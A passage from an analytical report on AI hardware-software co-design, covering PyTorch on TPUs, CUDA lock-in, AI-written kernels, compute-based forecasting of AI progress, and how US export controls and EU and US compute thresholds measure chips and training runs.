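Popular functions did no better than obscure ones. Of the 43 PyTorch functions that ran on both chips, 81% were more than ten times slower on the TPU. In JAX, which Google designed together with the TPU, 92% of functions ran faster on the TPU. The PyTorch slowdowns probably exaggerate the problem for whole models. Sorting a list took 0.16 milliseconds on the GPU and 948 milliseconds on the TPU, which looks more like a fixed delay, such as compiling the function, than slow arithmetic. In a long training run, that delay would occur only once.

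Most developers outside Google use PyTorch, so its poor support on TPUs kept many of them away. TechInformed, citing Reuters, reports that Google had tuned TPUs for JAX and that PyTorch teams needed a lot of extra engineering to use TPUs. In 2025 Google's engineers wrote on the vLLM blog that developers could now serve PyTorch models on TPUs without changing the code. Patel and colleagues doubted this because the software supported so few models.

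Google's newer answer is TorchTPU, which it released as open source with Meta on 20 October 2026 (Simpson, 2026, *Introducing TorchTPU*). Basile, Ko and colleagues (2026) explain how it works in *TorchTPU*. PyTorch normally runs each operation immediately, which makes errors easy to find but leaves a TPU idle between small operations. TorchTPU keeps this behaviour but fuses successive operations into larger pieces as the program runs, which makes programs 50% to more than 100% faster than running the operations one at a time. For full speed, the developer can have XLA compile the whole model. TorchTPU also tolerates the small differences between processes that broke the older software.

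Google says it has tested training with TorchTPU on up to 8,000 Ironwood chips and reached as much as 52% of the chips' peak speed with Qwen3-8B, according to 智东西's *谷歌联手Meta奇袭英伟达，开源TorchTPU，给PyTorch代码搬家* (2026). That is a good result, since Patel and colleagues give 30% as a rule of thumb for training on Nvidia's GPUs. But Qwen3-8B is small and isn't a mixture of experts, so it avoids most of the communication that makes large models inefficient.

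TorchTPU leaves some work to the developer. Basile and colleagues often see models whose attention heads are 64 numbers wide, a common choice on GPUs, but current TPUs multiply most efficiently at 128 or 256. Changing that width means training a new model, so TorchTPU lets developers port an existing model but can't make it ideal for the chip. Amazon is also trying to close the gap between PyTorch and its own chips, and opened a public test version of TorchNeuron, its PyTorch software for Trainium, at about the same time, EconoTimes' *Google Open-Sources TorchTPU to Expand PyTorch Access to Its AI Chips* (2026) reports.

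### Which chips developers train on

Nvidia still dominates where developers disclose their hardware. In *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) searched the documentation, code and papers of the 4,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face for signs of the chips used to train them. They found signs of Nvidia chips in 1,581 of 3,876 models, and no sign of any chip in more than 40%. Nvidia therefore appears in at least two-thirds of the models with any sign of a chip.

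The method probably overstates Nvidia's share because it treats the use of CUDA as strong evidence. It could wrongly count a developer who trained on TPUs but published CUDA code for users as having trained on Nvidia chips. Zhipu was the only notable laboratory whose own documents recorded training on Huawei's Ascend chips. Ríos and colleagues found that Chinese developers increasingly mix domestic chips with Nvidia's, but much of their evidence comes from news reports.

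Anthropic shows that a large laboratory can avoid depending on one chip. It runs Claude on Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs and AMD's hardware, according to The Next Web. Patel and colleagues report that the company trained Claude Opus 4.5 on several kinds of chip, including TPUs. They credit this to former Google compiler engineers at Anthropic, who know the TPU software and write their own kernels.

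Their cost estimates put a price on that skill. For TPUs rented from Google, Patel and colleagues calculate that Anthropic breaks even with Nvidia's GB300 if it uses 19% of the TPU's peak speed, assuming the GB300 reaches 30% of its own. The saving on each useful operation is then

saving = 1 − 19% ÷ (share of the TPU's peak speed used)

At the 40% that the analysts think Anthropic can reach, the cheaper chip saves 52%. At 25% it would save 24%, and at 15% it would cost 27% more. These estimates come from a firm that sells such analysis and predate TorchTPU, but they show how much the decision can depend on software.

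Moving to another chip is harder to justify for a small developer, which has a smaller computing bill to save on. At METR's estimate of five engineer-years per architecture, and an assumed $1 million per engineer-year, a move costs $5 million. A move that cuts the computing bill by a quarter pays for itself within a year only if the annual bill exceeds $20 million. The cost is negligible for a laboratory that spends billions, but a start-up may be unable to justify it even when the other chip is clearly cheaper.

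### Can AI-written kernels dissolve CUDA's advantage?

If AI can write kernels for any chip, that $5 million should fall towards zero. Shan and colleagues write that "the CUDA moat is potentially dead", because OpenAI's AI-written kernels got Jalapeño running so quickly. Nvidia's Rubin had reached tape-out a month before Jalapeño, yet outsiders had seen only early results from it. Shan and colleagues suggest that starting from scratch may have helped OpenAI, since it didn't have to support older software.

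*KernelGenBench* offers more systematic evidence that the skill transfers. Zang and colleagues asked AI agents to write kernels for the same 110 basic operations on chips from Nvidia and three Chinese companies, and on two platforms they don't name. The table shows results for two of the agents, Claude Code (a general programming agent, using the Opus 4.6 model) and AutoKernel (which specialises in kernels, using the GLM-5.0 model). Speed is relative to the platform's existing kernel for the same operation, and counts only correct kernels.

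| Platform | Claude Code: correct | Claude Code: speed | AutoKernel: correct | AutoKernel: speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 92% | 0.86 | 87% | 1.00 |
| Moore Threads | 93% | 0.80 | 56% | 1.01 |
| Hygon | 88% | 0.87 | 64% | 0.99 |
| Iluvatar CoreX | 83% | 0.83 | 25% | 1.01 |
| Platform A | 89% | 0.18 | 53% | 0.82 |
| Platform B | 96% | 0.89 | 59% | 1.00 |

Claude Code was about as reliable on most of the other chips as on Nvidia's. It needed 1.3 to 2.1 times as many tokens there and up to twice the time, but the extra tokens cost little. The whole study used over 15 billion tokens for about $20,000, and at that average price the extra 89 million tokens on the most expensive platform cost about $120. Each kernel had a 30-minute limit, and newer models have since replaced Opus 4.6, so these results more likely understate than overstate what AI can do now.

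The same study also has good evidence that CUDA's advantage is not disappearing. On Platform A, Claude Code's correct kernels ran at less than a fifth of the speed of the existing ones. AutoKernel did well on Nvidia but failed three times out of four on Iluvatar CoreX, partly because that platform's compiler crashed or stalled, which is harder for an agent to get around than writing a kernel. The operations that matter most for serving large models were also the hardest. On Nvidia's chips, Claude Code got only 68% of the 50 specialised kernels from vLLM right, and four agent set-ups that Zang and colleagues compared all failed on 13 of them, including some for attention and mixtures of experts. Claude Code's correct kernels ran at about half the speed of Nvidia's own closed library of matrix routines.

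The strongest argument for CUDA's durability is that AI agents were already available to everyone in August 2026, including AMD, and large gaps remained. Quilici and colleagues found that Nvidia's chips served GLM-5.3 up to five times as cheaply as AMD's at 150 tokens a second per user. Serving the model on AMD's chips would have cost more even if the chips had been free, because customers would still have paid for power and hosting. One cause of AMD's weakness on long sessions lay outside its kernels. Until a recent release, AMD's platform lacked a function for moving many blocks of KV cache between the GPU and the host's memory in one batch.

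But AMD also has its own serving program, ATOM, which beat Nvidia's systems on performance per dollar for parts of the range on both GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. Most AI labs won't use it in production because it lacks many features they need. So the speed AMD's chips can reach is less of a problem than getting that speed in the open-source programs customers already run. Better AI should help with this, but people still have to review and maintain the code.

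Even Nvidia's older chips perform poorly on new models when nobody writes kernels for them. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* reports that the H100 generation served DeepSeek-R1 well for a long time but runs Kimi K3 poorly, because nobody has written the new kernels that model needs. Much of what people call CUDA's advantage is that engineers write kernels first for the chips most customers own. AI makes kernels easier to write, which should help the chips missing the most kernels most. It has probably already removed most of the kernel barrier for a leading laboratory that controls its own software, but the barrier is still large, though shrinking, for customers who rely on open-source software.

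### Contracts and shared ownership

Contracts can tie a developer to a supplier even if its software could move to other chips without extra work. Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon and Google average roughly $28 billion a year over the contracts. Its computing bill for the third quarter of 2026 implies spending of $39 billion a year. Any spending on AWS counts toward the Amazon minimum, so that contract ties Anthropic to a cloud company more than to a chip. Both contracts will constrain Anthropic less if its spending keeps growing.

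Investment has a similar effect. Patel and colleagues report that Google invested heavily in Anthropic to spread the use of TPUs, accepting no voting rights and a 15% limit on its stake. Amazon has invested too, so Anthropic's two largest chip partners are also shareholders who gain from its growth as well as its orders.

Nvidia also invests in its customers. Patel and colleagues think it does so to keep the leading laboratories buying its chips without cutting prices, because price cuts would alarm its shareholders. They estimate that OpenAI had saved about 30% on its Nvidia chips by late 2025 because it could threaten to buy TPUs, even though it had not yet deployed any. Nvidia's stakes in smaller cloud companies, such as CoreWeave and Lambda, give those companies a reason not to offer rival chips. A start-up that rents from one of them may have access only to Nvidia's hardware, even if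 its code would run on other chips.

### Telling lock-in from convenience

Nvidia's large market share does not by itself show lock-in, because its chips may be the best buy or the only ones available in quantity. A clearer sign would be a developer that keeps paying more for Nvidia's chips when it could get enough of a cheaper alternative. The discount that OpenAI obtained is evidence against lock-in among the largest buyers, since a threat to leave wins a discount only if the seller believes it.

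New laboratories offer another test, because they have no old code to rewrite. If they choose Nvidia as often as established laboratories do, price, supply or the skills of the engineers they hire must explain the choice better than the work of rewriting code does. If AI is eroding CUDA's advantage, the time other chips need to catch up with Nvidia after a new model comes out should shrink with each release, especially for models with unfamiliar layers. Once Anthropic has met its minimum payments, where it spends the rest of its computing budget should show which chips it prefers.

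Architectural lock-in is harder to observe because almost every accelerator is built to multiply matrices. When developers on different chips choose similar designs, as with Huawei's Pangu Ultra MoE and DeepSeek-V3, the resemblance may reflect this shared bias as much as good design. The most informative experiment would train a transformer and a rival architecture of the same size with equal compute, give both well-tuned kernels, and compare their quality and cost on several chips. If the rival did better per operation but worse per dollar, the hardware would be holding it back. Cheap AI-written kernels make this experiment more affordable, because developers have been unwilling to pay for tuning a rival architecture's kernels.

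## Does co-design make AI progress harder to forecast?

Most long-range forecasts of AI start from computing power, because chip factories and budgets are easier to predict than new ideas. Forecasters project the three terms of effective compute (spending, performance per dollar and algorithmic efficiency), multiply them, and estimate capability from the result. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses this method and conservatively estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. Co-design complicates every step of this calculation, some much more than others.

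### From chips to capability

1. Project how much developers will spend on chips. *From AGI to ASI* puts the growth at about 2.5-fold a year over the past decade. Nvidia's sales appear in its accounts, but Google and Amazon build chips mainly for themselves, so analysts have to estimate what those chips cost.
2. Multiply by performance per dollar, which has risen 1.49-fold a year since 2023, to get the peak speed of all the chips. A chip's peak speed doesn't show whether a model can use its narrow number formats.
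3. Multiply by the length of the training run and by utilisation, the share of peak speed that the run achieves. Kernels, networks and the shape of the model all change utilisation, and laboratories rarely publish it.
4. Multiply by algorithmic efficiency. This input is partly a matter of judgement. Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model* starts from progress in image recognition, about 2.5-fold a year, and adjusts it by a factor that Epoch took from an internal poll. Some methods also pay off only in large training runs. In an invented example, Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, imagines a mixture of experts that is 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary model in a small run and 4 times as efficient in a large one. Better chips then raise algorithmic efficiency too, and a forecaster can't project the two separately.
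5. Convert effective compute into capability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a rate from research on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which merges many benchmarks into one scale. The index rises about 6.5 points each time effective compute grows by a factor of e, about 2.7, so a doubling adds 6.5 × ln 2 ≈ 4.5 points.

The last step works only while labs train their models in roughly the same way. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the highest ECI score has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At 6.5 points per factor of e, this implies that effective compute grows 8.6-fold a year, close to the estimate in *From AGI to ASI*. But the trend for models without reasoning was only 6 points a year, which implies 2.5-fold growth. Training compute alone grew 5-fold a year, so the conversion rate doesn't fit both periods.

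### Two labs with the same chips

Suppose two laboratories each train a model for 90 days on 100,000 GPUs in Nvidia's GB200 racks. Each GPU has a peak speed of 2,500 trillion FLOP/s in a 16-bit format.

100,000 × 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 7.8 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 1.9 × 10^27 operations

The first laboratory uses 30% of the peak and performs about 5.8 × 10^26 operations. The second has better kernels and a model that suits the chip, so it uses 60% and performs about 1.2 × 10^27. An outsider who counts the chips and assumes 30% for both underestimates the second laboratory's total by a factor of two. Assuming 40% for both makes the first estimate a third too high and the second a third too low.

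On the ECI scale, a factor of two corresponds to 4.5 points, or about four months of progress at the current rate. If the second laboratory also trains in FP8 and the first doesn't, the gap could grow to a factor of four, or eight months.

Published utilisation figures for training do differ this much, ranging from 11.67% in an open recipe for DeepSeek-V4-Pro on Ascend chips to 52% in Google's test of a small model on TPUs.

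But utilisation can't exceed 100%, so a laboratory that has reached 60% can't double it again. If one laboratory stays at 30% and the other at 60%, their computing power still grows at the same rate. Utilisation makes a growth forecast wrong only if it changes during the period the forecast covers.

### Why co-design could hurt forecasts

Chips that companies build for their own use are the hardest to count. Epoch AI's sales data leaves out Microsoft's Maia, Meta's MTIA, Tesla's Dojo and the chips of Cerebras and Groq. Epoch's figures for the last quarter of 2025 imply that chips from companies other than Nvidia provided at most 27% of the computing performance sold, so miscounting all of them by 30% would change the industry total by at most about 8%. But the same miscount would put a forecast for Google DeepMind off by nearly the full 30%, because it depends almost entirely on TPUs.

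Gains also come in steps. Epoch estimates that chips bought in 2024 offered 23% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2023, and that chips bought in 2025 offered 91% more than those bought in 2024. A forecaster who expected another 23% gain in 2025 would have underestimated that year's performance per dollar by about a third. Co-design can make the steps sharper, because a new number format helps only after the chip, the kernels and the model are all ready for it.

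Laboratories keep training efficiency secret because the details would help their rivals. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic showed internal evidence to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could accelerate other developers. Laboratories have an obvious reason to hide how they tune for a particular chip, since any rival with the same chip could copy it.

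### Why co-design could help forecasts

Chips take years to plan, and their buyers need advance notice. In *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, Nesov points out that Nvidia has to announce its systems earlier than Google does because it sells them to outside customers. Nvidia has announced its Rubin Ultra racks for 2027, but Nesov doesn't expect customers to finish installing most of them until 2029.

Because chips and models are closely coupled, forecasters can also estimate how large a model each company can afford to serve. Nesov predicts that Rubin Ultra will let companies without large numbers of TPUs, such as OpenAI, serve flagship models on the scale that Ironwood made possible for Google and Anthropic in 2026 and 2027. A chip's specifications can also reveal its owner's plans, as Jalapeño's emphasis on FP4 does.

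Data centre construction and chip contracts also give forecasters early evidence of future computing capacity. *Trends in AI* estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. The largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, and Epoch expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. Anthropic's plans to buy TPU capacity extend to 2031. AI may speed up the design of new chips, but it can do much less to speed up their manufacture and installation.

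### The forecasting record for hardware

Forecasts of performance per dollar have been fairly accurate over several years but poor from one year to the next. A common rule of thumb, based on FP32 speeds, was growth of 1.4-fold a year, while Epoch's estimate for 2023 to 2025 is 1.49-fold. Over three years, the rule predicts a 2.7-fold gain and Epoch's rate gives 3.3-fold, so the rule's forecast is about 17% too low. The long-run average is steadier than the yearly figures suggest, since the 37-fold gain from Nvidia's P100 to its GB300 over nine years also works out at 1.49-fold a year.

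A forecaster who followed Nvidia's announcements could also have predicted the 2025 jump. Nvidia announced its Blackwell chips in March 2024, and according to Epoch, they accounted for 20% of spending on AI chips in the last quarter of that year and 79% a year later. It was harder to predict how quickly Nvidia could deliver them.

Forecasts of total computing power have also been close. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) used supply-chain bottlenecks to predict that the world's AI computing power would grow about 2.25-fold a year until the end of 2027. *Trends in AI* puts the growth in computing power sold each quarter at 2.5-fold a year. But Dean measured computing power in H100-equivalents, based on arithmetic speed, and called that speed a strong proxy for inference capacity too. By Li's index, the capacity to run AI agents has since outgrown 8-bit arithmetic by a factor of 1.8 in one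 year, and much of that gap comes from the kind of improvements co-design aims for.

Co-design can make a forecast irrelevant without proving it wrong. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* modelled how far transistors could shrink and predicted that GPUs would level off between 2027 and 2035, at 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s in FP32. The H100's ordinary units do less than 7 × 10^13 in FP32, so the limit may still hold. But AI developers have moved to formats that the forecast didn't cover, and Nvidia's Vera Rubin reaches 3.5 × 10^16 FLOP/s in one of them, FP4. Even if an FP4 operation counts as only an eighth of an FP32 one, that is more than four times the upper limit.

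### OpenAI's pretraining loss

A sharper test came in November 2026. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of the company's own code. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5's uncertainty about each token was equivalent to choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and the later model's to choosing among 2.1.

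METR analysed the figures for 13 models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). It fitted two straight lines, leaving out an unreleased internal model, and found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

Better chips alone can't explain the change. If loss falls by a fixed amount each time effective compute doubles, and OpenAI's effective compute for pretraining grew 5-fold a year before the break, then a slope 7.1 times as steep would require growth of 5^7.1, or about 90,000-fold, a year. Performance per dollar at best doubles each year. OpenAI's own chip, Jalapeño, can't have contributed either, because it was not yet in service and is for inference only.

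A likelier explanation is that much of the earlier growth in computing power never reached OpenAI's base models. gw (2026), a pseudonymous author on the forum LessWrong, argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. On this account, OpenAI fixed the problem around March 2026, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and used spare computing power for several larger runs in quick succession. If so, hardware would explain why OpenAI could make the larger runs, but not their timing. Nvidia's 72-GPU racks may also have helped, because their large shared memory makes bigger mixtures of experts practical.

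Better training data are another possible cause unrelated to chips. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with public recipes and data from each year between 2019 and 2025. Newer data reduced the compute needed for a given result 12-fold, and newer model designs reduced it 3.7-fold. Their runs used at most 10^19 operations, a tiny fraction of a frontier model's compute, so the split may differ at full scale.

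The size of the break is uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the sample of unseen text is small. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, though he doubts this explanation himself. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer, each one is harder to predict, which would have hidden some progress before 2026 and made the later slope look steeper.

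METR fits loss against release date, not compute, so its fit can't separate the effect of chips from that of utilisation, data or algorithms. Separating them would require OpenAI to publish the training compute and utilisation for each model.

Loss also doesn't measure the abilities that models gain in reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Co-design may matter more for reinforcement learning because it depends heavily on memory bandwidth. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that at a fixed loss, open models still improve 52% as fast as the best open models do (95% interval 35% to 75%).

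### Working around missing numbers

Forecasters can estimate computing power from several kinds of evidence. The chip sales database on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page uses financial reports and company disclosures to estimate computing power, electricity use and spending. Satellite pictures show a data centre's construction progress and how much cooling equipment it has, from which forecasters can roughly estimate its electrical power.

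Estimating computing capacity from power use still requires knowing the chip. A gigawatt would run about 6,900 of Nvidia's GB200 racks, with a combined peak of 1,240 exaFLOP/s in a 16-bit format, or about 1,790 of Huawei's CloudMatrix systems, with a combined peak of 540 exaFLOP/s. Neither power nor sales data measure how heavily the chips are used, but a forecaster can narrow the range by comparing a laboratory's reported training runs with its estimated hardware.

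Forecasters can instead ignore chips and measure capability directly, which captures the benefits of co-design without anyone having to identify them. But *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Different tests can also show different rates of progress. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, one of four measures showed no acceleration after reasoning models arrived.

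Benchmarks may also be poor guides to practical work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of tasks that AI should manage, extrapolated from benchmarks, with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Part of the gap probably arises because benchmark tasks are tidier than real ones.

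### How large is the added error?

The table below compares the different errors on the ECI scale. For chips, Epoch's 90% interval is growth of 1.36- to 1.66-fold a year. For algorithms, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a 90% interval of 1.54- to 6.75-fold a year. Co-design appears twice because it can cause a one-off difference in utilisation or add a yearly gain of unknown size, which the earlier calculation estimated at between 1.17- and 1.8-fold. The last column assumes progress of 14 points a year.

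| Source of error in a three-year forecast | Range | Ratio of high to low after three years | ECI points | Months of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | 30% or 60% | 2 | 4.5 | 4 |
| Yearly gain from co-design | 1.17- to 1.8-fold | 3.6 | 8.4 | 7 |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.36- to 1.66-fold a year | 1.8 | 3.9 | 3 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.54- to 6.75-fold a year | 84 | 29 | 25 |

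If the errors are independent, chips and algorithms together give a range of about 29 points. Adding uncertainty about utilisation widens it by about 1%, and adding uncertainty about yearly gains from co-design widens it by about 4%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a narrower range for algorithms, 2- to 6-fold a year, which still amounts to 21 points over three years. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3- to 60-fold, which would make co-design matter even less. The change in training methods that produced reasoning models was also a larger source of error than co-design. Extending the earlier trend of 6 points a year for three years would have given a forecast 24 points below the new trend.

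Co-design matters far more to a forecast of which laboratory will lead than to a forecast of overall progress. In September 2026 the top three models were within four points of each other on the ECI, less than the 4.5 points that a twofold difference in utilisation is worth. An outsider who knew exactly how many chips each laboratory owned could still easily rank the laboratories in the wrong order.

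## Does co-design make AI harder to govern?

Governments regulate AI partly through computing power, because chips are easier to track than ideas. The United States restricts which chips companies may export, and the European Union and some US states put extra duties on developers whose training runs exceed a set number of operations. Legislators have also proposed building checks into the chips themselves. These rules rely on numerical measures of how powerful a chip or training run is, and co-design changes how much performance a developer can get at the same measured level.

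### How the United States scores a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the export controls. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines a score called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

A chip that does 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second scores 4,800, and so does one that does 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Halving the width of the numbers usually doubles the speed, so most chips get the same score in every format. If the scores differ, the highest is the official one. OpenAI's Jalapeño scores 27,200 in FP8 and 53,600 in FP4, so its official score is 53,600. When a chip multiplies two numbers of different widths, the score is based on the wider one. A future chip built for DeepSeek's mixture of FP4 weights and FP8 activations would therefore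 score as an 8-bit chip.

BIS also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced silicon in square millimetres. It added this measure to stop buyers from combining many small chips that each stay under the limit.

The 2023 rule puts a data-centre chip in the strictest category if its TPP is at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. A second category covers somewhat weaker or less dense chips. The rule lists TPUs by name alongside GPUs, so chips that companies design for their own use are not exempt. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has checked more than 900 chip products against these criteria. It found that the rule would cover even an ordinary CPU that exceeded the performance limits, though BIS may not have intended this.

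### Chips built to the limit

Nvidia designed two chips around earlier versions of the rules. The first version, in October 2022, covered a chip only if it exceeded both a limit on processing performance and a limit of 600 GB/s on its links to other chips. Nvidia made one of the two chips, the H800, by slowing the H100's links to 400 GB/s without slowing its matrix arithmetic, and DeepSeek designed V3 around the slower links. In 2023 BIS dropped the limit on links, and the H800's TPP of about 15,800 was well over the performance limit.

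Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, does 296 trillion FP8 operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368. Its die is 814 square millimetres, so its density is 2.9. Both numbers are just under the limits of the second category, which covers chips with a TPP of at least 2,400, and chips with a lower TPP if their density is at least 3.2.

But the H20, though poor for training, was good for serving models. It reads memory at about 4 TB/s, faster than the H100's 3.35 TB/s, and neither TPP nor density includes memory bandwidth. By the roofline model, the H20 reaches its peak compute rate when about 37 tokens share each read of an FP8 weight, compared with about 295 for the H100. Memory bandwidth limits the speed of decode for a single user, so the H20 would be about 20% faster than the H100 there, although its TPP is only 15% as high.

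In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would now need a licence to export the H20, because of the chip's memory and interconnect bandwidth. The government allowed sales again that summer.

### The rules in late 2026

The next change to the rules took memory into account. Under a rule in the Federal Register (2026) of 15 January, BIS considers licences for China case by case if a chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. Previously it presumed that it would refuse. BIS names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The exporter has to meet several conditions:

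- The chip was already on sale in the United States, and exports won't delay orders from US customers.
- Shipments to China stay at or below half of the volume shipped to US customers.
- An independent US laboratory tests a sample of each shipment to confirm the chip's specifications.
- The buyer screens its own customers, and the application lists any remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

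The table applies these measures to chips from earlier sections. The last column anticipates the remote-access rule described below.

| Chip | Fastest format (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Chips needed to reach a total TPP of 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 (FP8) | 15,800 | 4,800 | 758 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 2,500 (FP8) | 20,000 | 4,900 | 600 |
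| Nvidia B200 | 9,000 (FP4) | 36,000 | 8,000 | 333 |
| Google Ironwood | 4,614 (FP8) | 36,900 | 7,370 | 325 |
| Google TPU 8i | 10,100 (FP4) | 40,400 | 8,601 | 297 |
| Google TPU 8t | 12,600 (FP4) | 50,400 | 6,528 | 238 |
| OpenAI Jalapeño | 13,400 (FP4) | 53,600 | 15,400 | 224 |

The TPU 8t's TPP is 12,600 × 4 = 50,400, which is 10.5 times the 4,800 threshold for the strictest controls and 2.4 times the limit for case-by-case review. Its memory bandwidth also exceeds the limit for review, but by only 28 GB/s. Google kept the 8t's memory modest because the chip is mainly for pre-training, so a limit on bandwidth alone would barely cover the most powerful training chip in the TPU family. Trainium3 is under both limits, but Amazon rents it out through its cloud and would have to decide to sell it.

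In May 2026 BIS confirmed that the licence requirement also covers companies headquartered in China when they operate elsewhere. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), this resolved an ambiguity created when the government abandoned an earlier set of rules. Quartz (2026) reports that the question was whether Chinese AI companies had been able to get high-end chips through operations in countries such as Malaysia. BIS still presumes it will refuse these licences, even for an H200. On paper, a Chinese company has a better chance of importing H200s into China than of installing them in its own data centre in Malaysia.

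Chinese companies could also rent chips that someone else owned. On 15 November, BIS (2026) released a rule to stop customers from getting around the controls through data centres in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how it works. Since 19 November, anyone who exports or transfers controlled chips needs a licence if they know a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means a total TPP above 12 million, at one site or across several linked sites. Data centres that already provided this much computing power have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

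A limit of 12 million TPP is low by the standards of frontier training. A little over four of Nvidia's 72-GPU GB200 racks reach it. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s with a total TPP of about 32 million, 2.7 times the limit. DeepSeek reports that the final training run took about 2.8 million GPU-hours, so a cluster of 758 H800s, right at the limit, would have needed about five months. A Chinese developer could therefore still train a model like V3 on rented chips without a licence, but it would take longer.

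The rule probably restricts training more than serving. Chips that train one model have to exchange data constantly, so they need to be at one site or at linked sites. Users' requests are independent of each other, so a company could in principle serve them from several unconnected data centres that each stay under the limit. Better co-design also gets more out of the permitted 12 million. On the B200, new kernels raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's throughput 1.7-fold in six weeks without changing the chips' TPP.

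### Thresholds that count operations

Laws on AI developers set thresholds based on the computation used to train a model rather than on the chip. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model for serious risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both from 2025, set the threshold for frontier models at 10^26 operations.

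These thresholds count every operation equally, whatever its precision, so the number format can decide whether a run is covered. Suppose a developer trains for 30 days (2.6 million seconds) on a full pod of 9,600 TPU 8t chips and reaches 40% of peak speed:

FP4: 121 × 10^18 × 0.4 × 2.6 × 10^6 ≈ 1.25 × 10^26 operations

FP8: 60.5 × 10^18 × 0.4 × 2.6 × 10^6 ≈ 6.3 × 10^25 operations

The FP4 run is over California's threshold, and the FP8 run on the same chips for the same time is well under it. A run that uses FP4 for only some of its operations crosses the threshold when that share reaches about three-quarters.

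The two runs would be about the same size if measured the way BIS measures chips, since 1.25 × 10^26 × 4 bits roughly equals 6.3 × 10^25 × 8 bits. The AI laws, however, are meant to identify capable models. If a model learns as much from an FP4 operation as from an FP8 one, the FP4 run produces the more capable model, and the plain count of operations is the better guide. Weighting by bits would be better for these laws only if low precision greatly reduces accuracy, and there is little public evidence on pre-training in FP4.

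A developer can also keep the training recipe fixed and change only the format. The number of operations stays the same, but the run finishes sooner in FP4. An outsider who knows only the number of chips and the length of the run therefore can't tell whether it crosses the threshold, because the number of operations done in that time also depends on the format and the share of peak speed the chips reach.

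The design of the model matters more than the format. DeepSeek-V3 takes about 250 billion operations per training token and Llama 3.1 405B about 2,448 billion. Both developers trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens:

V3: 250 × 10^9 × 15 × 10^12 ≈ 3.8 × 10^24 operations

Llama 3.1 405B: 2,448 × 10^9 × 15 × 10^12 ≈ 3.7 × 10^25 operations

Llama is over the EU's threshold and V3 isn't, although V3 matches or beats Llama in DeepSeek's own benchmark results. Since mixtures of experts are now common, a fixed threshold covers fewer models of a given ability than it did when lawmakers chose it. Growth in training compute has hidden this effect, because the largest training runs are far over both thresholds.

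California counts integer operations as well as floating-point ones, but the EU's definition covers only operations involving floating-point numbers, so it would exclude a run in INT8 if read literally. This has little practical effect for now, because developers train large models in floating-point formats.

The United States briefly tried to control models directly. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added a control on the weights of the most advanced closed models, along with worldwide limits on chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, and Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule formally removed most of it, including the control on weights.

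### Checks inside the chip

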